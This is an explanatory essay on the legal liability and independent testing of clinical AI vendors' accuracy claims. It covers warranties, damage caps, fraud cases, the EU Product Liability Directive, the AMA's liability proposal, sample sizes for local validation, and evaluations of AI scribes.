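An express warranty is a seller's factual promise about a product that becomes part of the contract. Almost every US state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law for business transactions. Under these rules, a seller can give an express warranty without intending to or using the word "warranty". A statement of fact about the goods is enough if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, but praise or opinion is not.

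In *Royal Business Machines v. Lorraine* (1980), a federal appeals court held that a photocopier maker was giving an opinion when it told a dealer that its machines were of high quality, but could have been giving a warranty when it said that maintenance would cost no more than half a cent per copy. By the same reasoning, an AI vendor that calls its product "highly accurate" is probably giving an opinion, while one that claims "fewer than 1 severe error per 50,000 summaries" is probably giving a warranty, unless the contract disclaims it.

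A buyer doesn't always have to believe a warranty to enforce it. CBS doubted the seller's profit figures before it finished buying a group of magazines from Ziff-Davis. In 1990 New York's highest court let CBS sue anyway, because CBS had paid for the promise that the figures were right. Some states are stricter with buyers who had doubts, but a hospital that doubts a vendor's claimed error rate has good reason to get the rate written into the contract instead of arguing about whether it is true.

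The UCC's sales rules cover goods, and AI software may not qualify. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, partly because it came on a disk. Many hospitals now pay to use AI over the internet, and some courts treat such subscriptions as services. When a contract mixes goods and services, courts usually ask which part predominates. Ordinary contract law still enforces a promise written into a service contract. But the hospital may lose the UCC rules that make it easier to enforce informal statements as warranties, along with the implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose.

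### Disclaimers, earlier statements and caps

A vendor can advertise a very low error rate while promising nothing about accuracy in its contract. According to *Essential Checklist*, a 2025 guide for health care buyers by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, most AI vendors explicitly disclaim warranties about the accuracy of their output.

Under the UCC, if a contract contains a specific warranty and a general disclaimer that cannot reasonably be read together, the warranty takes precedence. In *Consolidated Data Terminals v. Applied Digital Data Systems* (1983), computer terminals ran much more slowly than their specifications stated, and a federal appeals court enforced the stated speed despite a general disclaimer.

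This rule is much less useful if the figure appeared only in a brochure or a sales call. Most commercial contracts contain a merger clause, which declares that the written document is the whole agreement. Courts then generally refuse to let a buyer use the seller's earlier statements to add to or contradict the contract. The hospital can therefore be barred from relying on the figure whether or not the disclaimer was valid.

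Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026) suggests asking for a warranty that the product will substantially conform to its documentation and specifications. Such a warranty covers accuracy only if the documentation states it, so a hospital should attach the vendor's test report to the contract, including the definition of a severe error. The law firm notes that the final wording depends on each side's leverage, which small and rural hospitals often lack.

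Even a valid warranty may be worth little. Contracts often cap the vendor's total liability and exclude consequential damages, which are losses that result from using a product, such as payments to injured patients. The UCC allows businesses to agree to this exclusion unless it is unconscionable, which is hard for a hospital with its own lawyers to prove. A hospital also usually has only four years from delivery to sue for breach of warranty, even if it discovers the problem later, and an error that occurs once in 1,000 summaries could take a while to notice.

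### A $1.2 million loss under a $300,000 cap

In the earlier example, a hospital lost $1.2 million a year because it believed the vendor's claim that severe errors occurred in 1 in 50,000 cases, when the true rate was 1 in 1,000. If the vendor had warranted its figure in a contract that capped damages at one year's fee, the hospital could have recovered at most $300,000.

If the hospital wins, the vendor pays $300,000 and the hospital bears the other $900,000. Each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so if the case costs the hospital $150,000, it keeps only $150,000 of the compensation. If most of the loss is consequential and the contract excludes consequential damages, the hospital might not recover enough to pay its lawyers.

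The cap also affects how much each side would spend on testing beforehand. Suppose the vendor thinks there is a 20% chance that its figure is this wrong. If it had to repay the whole loss, a test that would reveal the error would be worth up to $240,000 to it, leaving aside any effect on sales. Under the cap, the test is worth only $60,000. It would still be worth paying $10,000 to have someone check 5,000 summaries, but a $100,000 study at several hospitals would cost the vendor more than it saves. More customers would raise both amounts, but the cap would still remove three-quarters of the vendor's incentive to test. The incentive shrinks further if some hospitals never notice the errors or decide not to sue.

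The hospital has more to gain from testing because it bears $900,000 of the loss. If it also thought there was a 20% chance that the figure was wrong, a test would be worth up to $180,000 to it. But a manager who has heard the vendor's claim might put the chance at 1%. The test would then be worth at most $9,000, so the manager would skip the $10,000 sample. The cap leaves most of the loss with the hospital, even though the vendor's false claim misled it about the risk.

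Without the cap, a hospital that expected full repayment would have less financial reason to check the vendor's claims, even though it knows its own patients and can often test the product on them cheaply. There is a good case for splitting the loss, but a cap of one year's fee is an odd way to do it, because the price of the software has little to do with how much harm it can cause or who could have prevented it.

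### Fraud and negligent misrepresentation

A hospital whose warranty claim fails may still be able to sue for fraud. It must generally prove that the vendor made a false statement of fact, that the vendor knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that the hospital reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Fraud is harder to prove than breach of warranty, but merger clauses and damage caps are less likely to block or limit a fraud claim.

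In *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011), restaurant owners in Dallas had leased a building that smelled of sewer gas after the landlord's manager told them it was problem-free. The Texas Supreme Court held that a standard merger clause did not bar their fraud claim, because the lease did not clearly say that they had not relied on the manager's statements. When a contract between experienced businesses does clearly say this, courts often enforce it. A hospital that bought software because of its advertised error rate should therefore not sign a statement that it relied on nothing the vendor said.

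An English case shows how much money can depend on proving fraud. The broadcaster BSkyB sued the technology company EDS over a customer service system. Their contract capped liability at £30 million. In 2010 a judge found that an EDS manager had lied about having properly analysed how long the work would take. The cap did not cover fraud, and EDS settled for £318 million. Vendors that advertise internal testing they have not done may face a similar risk, because they too are lying about the evidence for a claim.

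Negligent misrepresentation requires only carelessness, but many states restrict such claims when the parties have a contract, on the theory that the contract should decide who bears a financial loss. Alabama is unusually favourable to buyers because its statute treats even an innocent misstatement as legal fraud if the other party acted on it.

No published US decision appears to have awarded a hospital damages because an AI vendor's accuracy figure was false, though companies may have settled such disputes privately or taken them to arbitration. Without a published decision on point, a hospital's lawyer has to argue by analogy from cases about photocopiers, computer terminals and restaurants with odor problems.

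### What an injured patient can recover

The closest decided case about a patient is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, from Alabama (opinion on FindLaw). HeartWise sold clinics a heart screening programme whose software compared a patient's test results with fixed protocols and reported each result as normal or abnormal. The software was simpler than most products now sold as AI, but it raised the same legal questions.

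Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic that licensed the programme. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and Sampson wanted to know whether he had inherited it. The report described his heart ultrasound as normal. He collapsed and died less than three weeks after the clinic went over the results with him, and an autopsy found a different congenital heart condition. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled on each of her claims:

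- Negligence by HeartWise: rejected. The licence left final decisions about care to the clinic, and she had no evidence that HeartWise entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols.
- Fraud by HeartWise: revived. Sampson's mother testified that the family had looked at the company's website together before deciding to go.
- Fraud by the clinic: rejected. He saw the brochure and sign in its waiting room only after he had arrived for his appointment.
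- Malpractice by the clinic and doctors: reinstated, because they had never asked the lower court to dismiss it.

The court sent the case back without deciding whether the advertising was false or had caused the death. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, mentions only that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. That is correct for negligence, but the advertising claim survived and would worry a vendor's lawyer more.

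The widow's own cardiology expert testified that HeartWise's programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it. He did not blame the programme itself. A vendor can avoid liability for negligence this way even if its marketing never made clear who the product was for.

Sampson had seen the website, but most hospital patients never see a vendor's accuracy figure, so they cannot claim to have relied on it. The vendor's warranty to the hospital seldom helps them, because many states extend a seller's warranty only to the buyer's family, household and guests, though others extend it to anyone the product could be expected to affect.

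Patients might be able to base a claim on the hospital's reliance instead. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written glowing references for an administrator while allegedly knowing of sexual misconduct complaints against him. A student at his next school said he had molested her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the officials' districts, although she had never seen the references, because her school had relied on them and the danger to students was foreseeable. A patient could argue that a vendor's false error rate similarly led a hospital to drop a safeguard. No court seems to have accepted this argument about AI yet, and many states might not follow California.

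Product liability doesn't require reliance. In its strictest form, a company must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. US courts traditionally applied this rule to physical things. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had identified with a reference book. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book were not a product, but suggested that software might be. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to go ahead. This was an early ruling that did not decide whether the app was defective.

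The patient would still have to prove that the error rate, or the failure to warn about it, made the product defective. A single mistake would not be enough to prove this, because every diagnostic tool makes mistakes.

That leaves malpractice, usually the patient's most established route. The patient must show that a doctor failed to provide reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence and can also be liable for their own, for instance in choosing or supervising a tool. A successful patient can usually recover medical costs and lost earnings, as well as compensation for pain, which some states limit. Alabama allows only punitive damages for a wrongful death.

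The $300,000 cap in the vendor's contract does not bind the patient. But if the patient wins $1 million from the hospital, the hospital can recover at most $300,000 of it from the vendor.

Causation may be the hardest thing for the patient to prove. If reviewers catch 80% of severe errors, a patient can show that a review would probably have caught the error in their summary. If reviewers catch only 40%, the patient cannot meet the usual "more likely than not" test, even though reviews would have prevented harm to 40 of every 100 such patients.

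A convincing false claim can also help the doctor's defence, because the doctor may not have been negligent if a reasonable doctor would have believed the vendor. The vendor may then argue that it owed the patient no duty because a doctor made the final decision. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists this question among the hurdles for plaintiffs. It also notes that few negligent injuries of any kind lead to claims and that evidence of software-related claims is scant. A vendor therefore has little reason to expect that it will have to compensate patients for harm caused by a false figure.

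### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law will soon be much better for injured patients. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The new rules apply to products that go on the market after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

The revised directive ends the dispute over whether software is a product by counting it as one, including AI, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer is liable if its defective product injures someone, even if it took reasonable care, and a contract with the hospital cannot limit the patient's compensation. The developer of a defective model may be liable alongside the vendor that built a product on it.

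A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product. An exaggerated accuracy claim could therefore help prove a defect by raising the level of safety people are entitled to expect, even if the patient never read the claim.

The directive's rules on evidence may matter even more. A patient who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if the patient shows this is likely and the case's technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

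If an AI-generated summary in a French hospital omitted a patient's penicillin allergy, the patient could use the faulty summary and an expert's opinion to seek the vendor's test results. This would give the vendor a reason to keep good test records. An American patient might have to find out how often the software omits allergies before the vendor disclosed any evidence. Once the AI Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems apply, breaching them could also lead a court in France to presume that the software was defective.

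The directive won't help the hospital recover its $1.2 million, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, and leaves businesses' financial losses to contract law. A European hospital could therefore face the same $300,000 cap as an American one. No court has yet applied the revised rules, and judges will have to decide what error rate people are entitled to expect from software those people have never heard of.

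### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move liability away from doctors. In late October 2026 it published an issue brief that gives doctors, AI developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the brief targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. A vendor can use such a clause to make the customer cover the costs of claims against the vendor.

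In November the AMA called for legislation to put much of this into effect. Bettelheim reports that it would divide responsibility as follows:

| Party | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Doctors | Protection from liability when they use a product as intended and it injures a patient |
| AI companies | Duties to carry adequate insurance and to disclose limitations and performance data |
| Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors | Responsibility for harmful errors when they require the use of a specific product |

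The AMA argues that a doctor may be unable to check what information an AI system used. For example, the system could recommend a plausible treatment after reading incomplete laboratory results. Doctors who must use a tool they did not choose and cannot check have a strong case for protection from liability, but the case is weaker when they could have found the error by opening the patient's record.

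The phrase "as intended" could also cause trouble, because the vendor writes the instructions. If the vendor tells doctors to verify every summary against the full record, a busy doctor who skips this step loses the protection, even if the vendor clearly advertised the tool as a way to save time. Legislators would do better to ask whether the doctor used the tool as the vendor's marketing and instructions together led doctors to expect.

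Protecting doctors without making vendors liable would leave some patients with nobody to sue. A legislature that adopts the first part of the AMA's proposal should also adopt the insurance requirement. Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, but they have less reason to like the AMA's third demand. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

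AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an argument that current malpractice law may also lead doctors to reject an AI recommendation that differs from standard care, even when it is better, because following standard care is legally safer. Legal protection for doctors who follow AI recommendations could reduce this problem, but it would also weaken their reason to question bad ones.

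### Ways to make vendors stand behind their claims

Four other proposals would change who pays when a claim is false. The table applies them to the hospital that loses $1.2 million under a $300,000 cap, leaving out legal costs.

| Change | Vendor pays | Hospital's position |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to $300,000 | Bears at least $900,000 |
| Vendor can't disclaim its warranty, but the cap stays | Up to $300,000 | Bears at least $900,000, with a better chance of winning |
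| Vendor can't disclaim or cap its warranty | $1.2 million, if it has the money | Bears little |
| Refund if an early test fails | $300,000 | Avoids most of the loss by finding out sooner |
| Vendor indemnifies hospital for patients' claims | Whatever patients win, up to any limit | Bears its other losses |
| Legal protection for hospitals that tested locally | Up to $300,000 | Bears its own losses but pays patients less |

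Under the US Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975, a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product cannot disclaim implied warranties. Hospital software is not a consumer product, so a legislature would have to write a similar rule for it. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025, has not become law. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court for breach of express warranty, defective design and failure to warn, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*.

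Vendors can object that such a rule would raise prices. In the example, removing the cap exposes the vendor to another $900,000. A vendor with a 20% chance of being wrong would have to add $180,000 to its annual fee, and one with a 1% chance only $9,000. Prices would therefore rise most for vendors that have not tested their products, and buyers could learn something useful from the increase. The objection is more reasonable from vendors whose products are good but hard to test, since they would also have to charge for the uncertainty.

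A more serious objection is that vendors would replace their figures with phrases like "highly accurate", which a court would probably treat as opinion. Buyers could refuse to buy without a number, but many have not done so in the past. A warranty rule would work better with a duty to disclose specific results, because vendors could not then escape the warranty by saying less.

Performance guarantees with refunds avoid some of these problems. Suppose the vendor agrees to refund its $300,000 fee if reviewers find two or more severe errors in the first 5,000 summaries, and the reviewers catch 80% of such errors. A vendor whose true severe error rate is 1 in 50,000 has about a 0.3% chance of owing the refund, so the guarantee costs it about $900 on average. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 91% and the average cost is about $272,000. Only vendors with low error rates can afford to make this offer,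 so a buyer learns something from the offer itself. Grossman made the same argument about warranties in a 1981 paper on disclosure.

The refund is much less than the $1.2 million loss, but the hospital produces 5,000 summaries in about nine days and could return to full review before most of that loss occurred. The two sides need to agree in advance on what counts as a severe error and who decides, since the hospital gains $300,000 by finding a second one. Refunds work less well for claims about patients' health, where results may take years and depend on many things besides the software.

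An indemnity is more useful for injuries to patients because it covers claims that could far exceed the fee. Healio (2024) quotes advice that medical practices should "push back hard" and require vendors to cover liability for errors in AI output. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes a move towards indemnities with higher limits for tools that support clinical decisions than for administrative tools. Some contracts also require the parties to review the terms when the vendor materially updates the system.

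KevinMD's *clinical ai liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) argues that vendors who share the risk honestly will win the trust of careful clinicians, though this may be true only of clinicians who read their contracts.

An indemnity protects a hospital only to the extent that the vendor can pay. If the same fault costs ten hospitals $1.2 million each, the vendor owes $12 million, which could bankrupt a start-up and leave the hospitals with little. Insurance would help, but insurers dislike risks that produce many claims at once, and some have added exclusions for generative AI to their policies. However, Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance guarantees since 2018. An insurer that has to price the risk will ask for test results, which helps check the vendor's claim. A vendor that cannot get insurance at any reasonable price may not be ready to sell to hospitals.

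Compulsory insurance would still be harder on small vendors than on large ones. A legislature could base the minimum on the possible harm, so that software for billing codes needs less cover than software for medication lists. Contracts could also cap damages at the amount of the insurance instead of one year's fee. With $1 million of cover, the hospital in the example would bear $200,000 of its loss. It would still have some reason to test the software, and the vendor would have much more reason to do so than it has now.

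The last proposal would protect a hospital from some liability if it had tested the product on its own patients. Ohio did something similar in 2018, when it gave companies with a recognised cybersecurity programme a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. Baker Donelson says validation summaries and monitoring records can already serve as evidence that a hospital took reasonable care. But the same records can hurt a hospital that finds errors and uses the tool anyway, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the hospital not check for them. Legal protection could remove that reason for not checking.

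Patients would be worse off if a hospital could earn this protection with a token test. A review of 100 summaries, for example, would usually miss an error that occurs once in 1,000. The law would have to require hospitals to test a sample large enough to check the claim and to prove that they acted on the result. It should also leave the vendor fully liable to the patient. Small hospitals are less likely to test, so they would benefit least unless the law accepted tests that several hospitals ran together.

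Legislators should also avoid punishing hospitals for improving a product. Baker Donelson reports that a March 2026 discussion draft of a federal AI bill would let courts treat deployers that "substantially modify" a system as developers. Retraining Epic's second sepsis model on a hospital's own patients worked well at four health systems, but it might count as a substantial modification.

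## Independent testing of vendor claims

Warranties and refunds are hard to enforce unless someone other than the vendor measures how well the product works. Hospitals, regulators and researchers do this in several ways, but deployers can answer fewer of their questions with the cheaper methods.

### What each kind of test can establish

| Test | What testers do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
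|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of vendor data | Read the vendor's results and methods | Whether the evidence supports the claim | How the product does on other data |
| External validation | Run the product on past cases from places the developer did not use | Whether accuracy carries over to new places | Accuracy at any one hospital |
| Local validation | Run it on the deployer's own past cases | Accuracy on the deployer's patients | Whether it works on live data |
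| Silent running | Run it on live cases and hide the output from staff | Accuracy, timing and reliability in place | How staff respond to it |
| Randomised trial | Give it to some staff or patients at random | Whether it changes outcomes | Whether the effect lasts after an update |
| Monitoring after launch | Track results while staff use it | Whether performance is changing | Whether the product caused the change |

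An outside review can show that evidence is missing, but it can't supply that evidence. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a face recognition system for checking the identity of people who register for online services. The vendor had tested it on a sample that was too small and did not represent Ontario's population, and the responsible ministry did not address the problem. Some reviews are even more limited. According to *Disclosure or Marketing?*, the GovAI Coalition mainly checks whether vendors have completed its FactSheet, not whether their answers are accurate.

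External validation gives a buyer much better evidence, but a good result at one hospital may not hold at another. The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model, for example, varied greatly between hospitals. Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that repeated local validation should replace external validation. Their proposal goes too far, because many hospitals cannot run repeated local tests, and an external test can rule out a weak product before anyone buys it.

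Silent running can find problems that don't show up in past records. For example, a stored record may include a blood result that reached the hospital's computers an hour too late for the prediction that needed it. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation of AI for chest X-rays in which radiologists could not see the output. The team used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety documents.

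Silent running also avoids a problem with monitoring. If an alert prompts a nurse to treat a patient who would otherwise have collapsed, the record shows an alert and no collapse, so the successful alert looks like a false alarm. During silent running nobody acts on the alerts, so responses to them cannot distort the measurement, but patients do not benefit from the correct ones.

Only a randomised trial reliably separates a product's effect from everything else that changes when a hospital introduces it. McLeod Health piloted an AI scribe, software that drafts notes, without a control group. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* reports that time spent on notes fell by 28% among the 23 clinicians analysed, all of whom had used the scribe for more than a fifth of their visits. In a randomised trial at UCLA Health, doctors using a scribe called Nabla spent about 10% less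 time on each note than the control group, while those using another, DAX, showed no clear change. Both products improved doctors' well-being, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. The products and clinicians differed from McLeod's, so the study design may not explain the whole gap, but a hospital should expect before-and-after pilots to overstate a product's benefits.

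When a trial is impractical, a comparison group helps. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. The researchers subtracted the change in documentation time among the other clinicians from the change among adopters, and estimated that scribes saved 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patients. This method removes seasonal effects but does not fully rule out that clinicians who chose a scribe were already changing how they worked.

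### How many cases a local test needs

A hospital that wants to measure a sepsis tool's sensitivity can estimate the number of true cases it needs with

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ e²

Here s is the sensitivity it expects, e is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 33% and a margin of 5 percentage points:

n = 3.84 × 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 340

All 340 patients must have sepsis. If 7% of admissions have it, the hospital needs about 4,900 admissions (340 ÷ 0.07). A large hospital might reach that number in a month or two, but a small one with 2,000 admissions a year would need almost two and a half years.

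| Margin of error | True cases | Admissions, if 7% have sepsis | Time at 2,000 admissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 50 | 700 | 4 months |
| 8 points | 140 | 2,000 | 1 year |
| 5 points | 340 | 4,900 | 2.4 years |
| 2.5 points | 1,360 | 19,400 | 10 years |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of cases needed. Someone also has to decide which patients had sepsis. Reviewing 4,900 admissions at five minutes per record would take about 400 hours. Software can apply a standard definition much faster, but the choice of definition then affects the result.

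A small hospital can still catch a large overstatement. Suppose the vendor claims a sensitivity of 60%, and the hospital decides to reject the product if it detects fewer than 24 of 50 true cases. If the claim is right, the hospital has about a 3% chance of rejecting the product by mistake. If the true sensitivity is 33%, the hospital has about a 2% chance of accepting the product. Fifty cases are enough to tell 60% from 33%, but too few to measure the sensitivity precisely.

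The hospital would also need a large sample to check whether the tool works equally well for different groups. It would need about 49,000 admissions to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients.

### What pooling can and cannot solve

Ten hospitals with 2,000 admissions a year each would together reach 4,900 admissions in about three months. They could also share one team of reviewers and one definition of sepsis, which would make their results comparable.

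The pooled figure could still be wrong for all ten hospitals. If the tool catches 45% of cases at five of them and 21% at the other five, the average is 33%. Each hospital should therefore also see its own result. After a year, each would have about 140 true cases and a margin of error of roughly 8 points, small enough to detect a gap that large.

Pooling helps much less with very rare errors in AI-written summaries. Supporting a claimed severe-error rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. Twenty hospitals producing 20,000 summaries each per year would reach that number in nine months, but someone would have to read them all. If the vendor updated the software every three months, the hospitals would collect only 100,000 summaries from each version. Finding no severe errors in those would support a claimed rate below 1 in 33,000.

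A hospital would do better to choose safeguards for the error rate it can verify. If it checks 3,000 summaries and finds no errors, it can plan for a rate of up to 1 in 1,000 and treat the vendor's lower figure as unproven.

### A public comparison of face recognition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has compared face recognition software since 2000. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers cannot see. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a main dataset of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, which is larger than any city could assemble to test a system before buying it.

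Face recognition suits this approach because NIST already knows who is in each photograph, so a computer can check millions of answers. Hospital summaries have no similar set of correct answers to check against.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, published a report card for every algorithm submitted. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a report from the same year on how the accuracy of nearly 200 algorithms differed between demographic groups. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A police department could look up the results for the algorithm it was considering, and the FTC used NIST's rankings to point out that IntelliVision's algorithms had not been among the top 100.

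Vendors evidently value the tests. By early 2023, NIST had evaluated more than 300 algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The share of searches that missed a matching photograph in the database fell from about 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. NIST credited most of this improvement to a new kind of neural network, so the ranking may have contributed only a little.

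Participation in NIST's tests is voluntary, however, and Amazon did not submit Rekognition for the 2019 demographic report, although police were using it. Vendors can also easily use their rankings as advertising. *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (SecurityWorldMarket, August 2026) repeats Idemia's announcement that it placed first in most of the tested scenarios. When a test has more scenarios, more vendors can truthfully claim to be first in one.

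NIST also tests an algorithm without the camera, the lighting, the chosen threshold or the officer who reads the result. Biometric Update mentions a separate Department of Homeland Security programme that tests systems in a simulated field setting. A buyer could use NIST's ranking to make a shortlist and a field test to choose from it.

### FDA review and the tools outside it

Unlike NIST, which runs face recognition software itself, the FDA normally reviews a medical AI manufacturer's evidence without running the product. In the FDA's most common procedure, called 510(k), the manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This doesn't require evidence that the device improves patients' health.

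*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion piece by a company founder in The Regulatory Review, reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025 and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them. The low figure is reasonable for many products, since a tool that measures a tumour on a scan can be tested against experts' measurements. The lack of a randomised trial would be a serious gap for a product whose vendor claims it prevents deaths.

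Buyers also learn less from FDA review than the agency does. A 2025 analysis cited in The Regulatory Review found that most public 510(k) summaries lacked details of the study design, sample size and patients' demographics. A hospital often cannot tell from these summaries whether the test patients resembled its own. Published research doesn't always fill the gap. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 36 AI products for reading eye images in Europe, Australia and America. It found no peer-reviewed evidence for seven of them and only one validation study for each of another eight.

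The FDA never reviews many of the AI tools used in hospitals. US law excludes some decision-support software from the agency's authority if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and many generative AI assistants also fall outside that authority. Hospitals may have no outside review of these products, and after December 28 they will no longer have the federal model cards either.

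Registration with a regulator makes somebody answerable for a product, but it does not show that an outsider has tested it. The Auditor General of Ontario praised England's health service for telling hospitals to use only AI scribes that have registered as Class I medical devices and met its clinical requirements. But Britain generally lets manufacturers of Class I devices, its lowest-risk category, certify their own compliance.

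### The dispute over assurance laboratories

In 2024 Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed in *JAMA* a national network of assurance laboratories that would test AI products on health systems' patient data and report the results. A small hospital could then consult an independent evaluation that it could not afford to run itself. Several of those making the proposal were leaders of CHAI, the group behind the voluntary model card, and CHAI then began drawing up standards for certifying such laboratories.

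The main objection to the testing labs proposed by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) was about who would run them, since some of CHAI's members develop AI themselves. In 2024, several House Republicans warned the FDA that the plan could let established companies judge their competitors. Start-ups also had reason to worry about the cost of another approval. In 2025, the Trump administration's health department publicly distanced itself from the coalition.

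The critics are right about the conflict of interest, but shared testing can avoid it. NIST sells no face recognition software, which is one reason vendors accept its rankings. A hospital's laboratory should not grade a sepsis model if the hospital develops a competing one. The network could assign each product to a laboratory with no stake in it and publish the methods so that others could repeat the test.

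The patients whose data a laboratory uses for testing matter as much as who owns the laboratory. If most laboratories are at academic centres, their results may not apply to a rural hospital, and a certificate could give that hospital false confidence. Small hospitals would gain more from a network that included their own patients. The debate so far has mostly been about who should control the laboratories, and there is little evidence on whether they would lead hospitals to buy better products.

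### What buyers found when they tested AI scribes

Ontario tested AI scribes before putting vendors on an approved list from which health care providers can buy. Its procurement agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. The Auditor General found at least one kind of inaccuracy in the notes from all 20 approved vendors:

- Nine systems invented information, such as a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned.
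- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, and six did so in both.

Two recordings are too few to estimate any vendor's error rate. All the products were also tested on the same conversations, so one unclear drug name could have caused many of the errors. Still, 12 of 20 products got a drug wrong, which is a good reason to require doctors to check every note. Ontario's guidelines told doctors to check, but the systems did not have to make them confirm that they had.

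The agency had this evidence but gave it almost no weight. Accuracy counted for 20 of a vendor's 530 possible points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. Approval required 371 points in total but no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still won approval. The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score for it. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), the government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations.

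In February 2025 the US Veterans Health Administration ran a harder test. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) describes how 16 specialists saw simulated patients while two ambient scribes recorded each visit. Some scenarios included interpreters or noisy interruptions. The specialists gave the scribes' notes an average of 36.2 out of 50. They reported invented examination findings, and one described a note that listed a patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them. Brunner and colleagues designed the scenarios to be difficult, and they point out that scribes have scored better in ordinary clinical use.

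McLeod's test did more to prevent vendors from influencing the results. Three of the four vendors recorded 15 scripted visits in the room and handed over their notes immediately, with no chance to edit them. A panel of 25 evaluators then ranked the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them. The winner received 57 points and the runner-up 44, but McLeod bought from the runner-up. Physicians and technical staff preferred how that product worked with their Epic records and liked its extra features. The decision may well have been right, since a scribe that staff find awkward saves little time. But McLeod cancelled a planned side-by-side trial that could have shown how much accuracy it was giving up.

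Smaller studies have found similarly mixed results. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for Canadian primary care and rated their notes good to excellent, but omissions persisted, so all of them needed review. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' own notes. The AI notes were more thorough, but their higher total obscures a slight loss in accuracy, the measure that matters most for safety. With only 18 pairs of notes, that loss could be due to chance.

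### Medicare's AI pilot

Records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot, show what monitoring can find when a product goes live before testing is complete. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed advance approval for certain treatments to be sure Medicare will pay. Private companies use AI to review the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records and released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more pages on October 27.

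According to the first release, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned Medicare's managers about a month before launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The managers kept to the launch date despite the warning.

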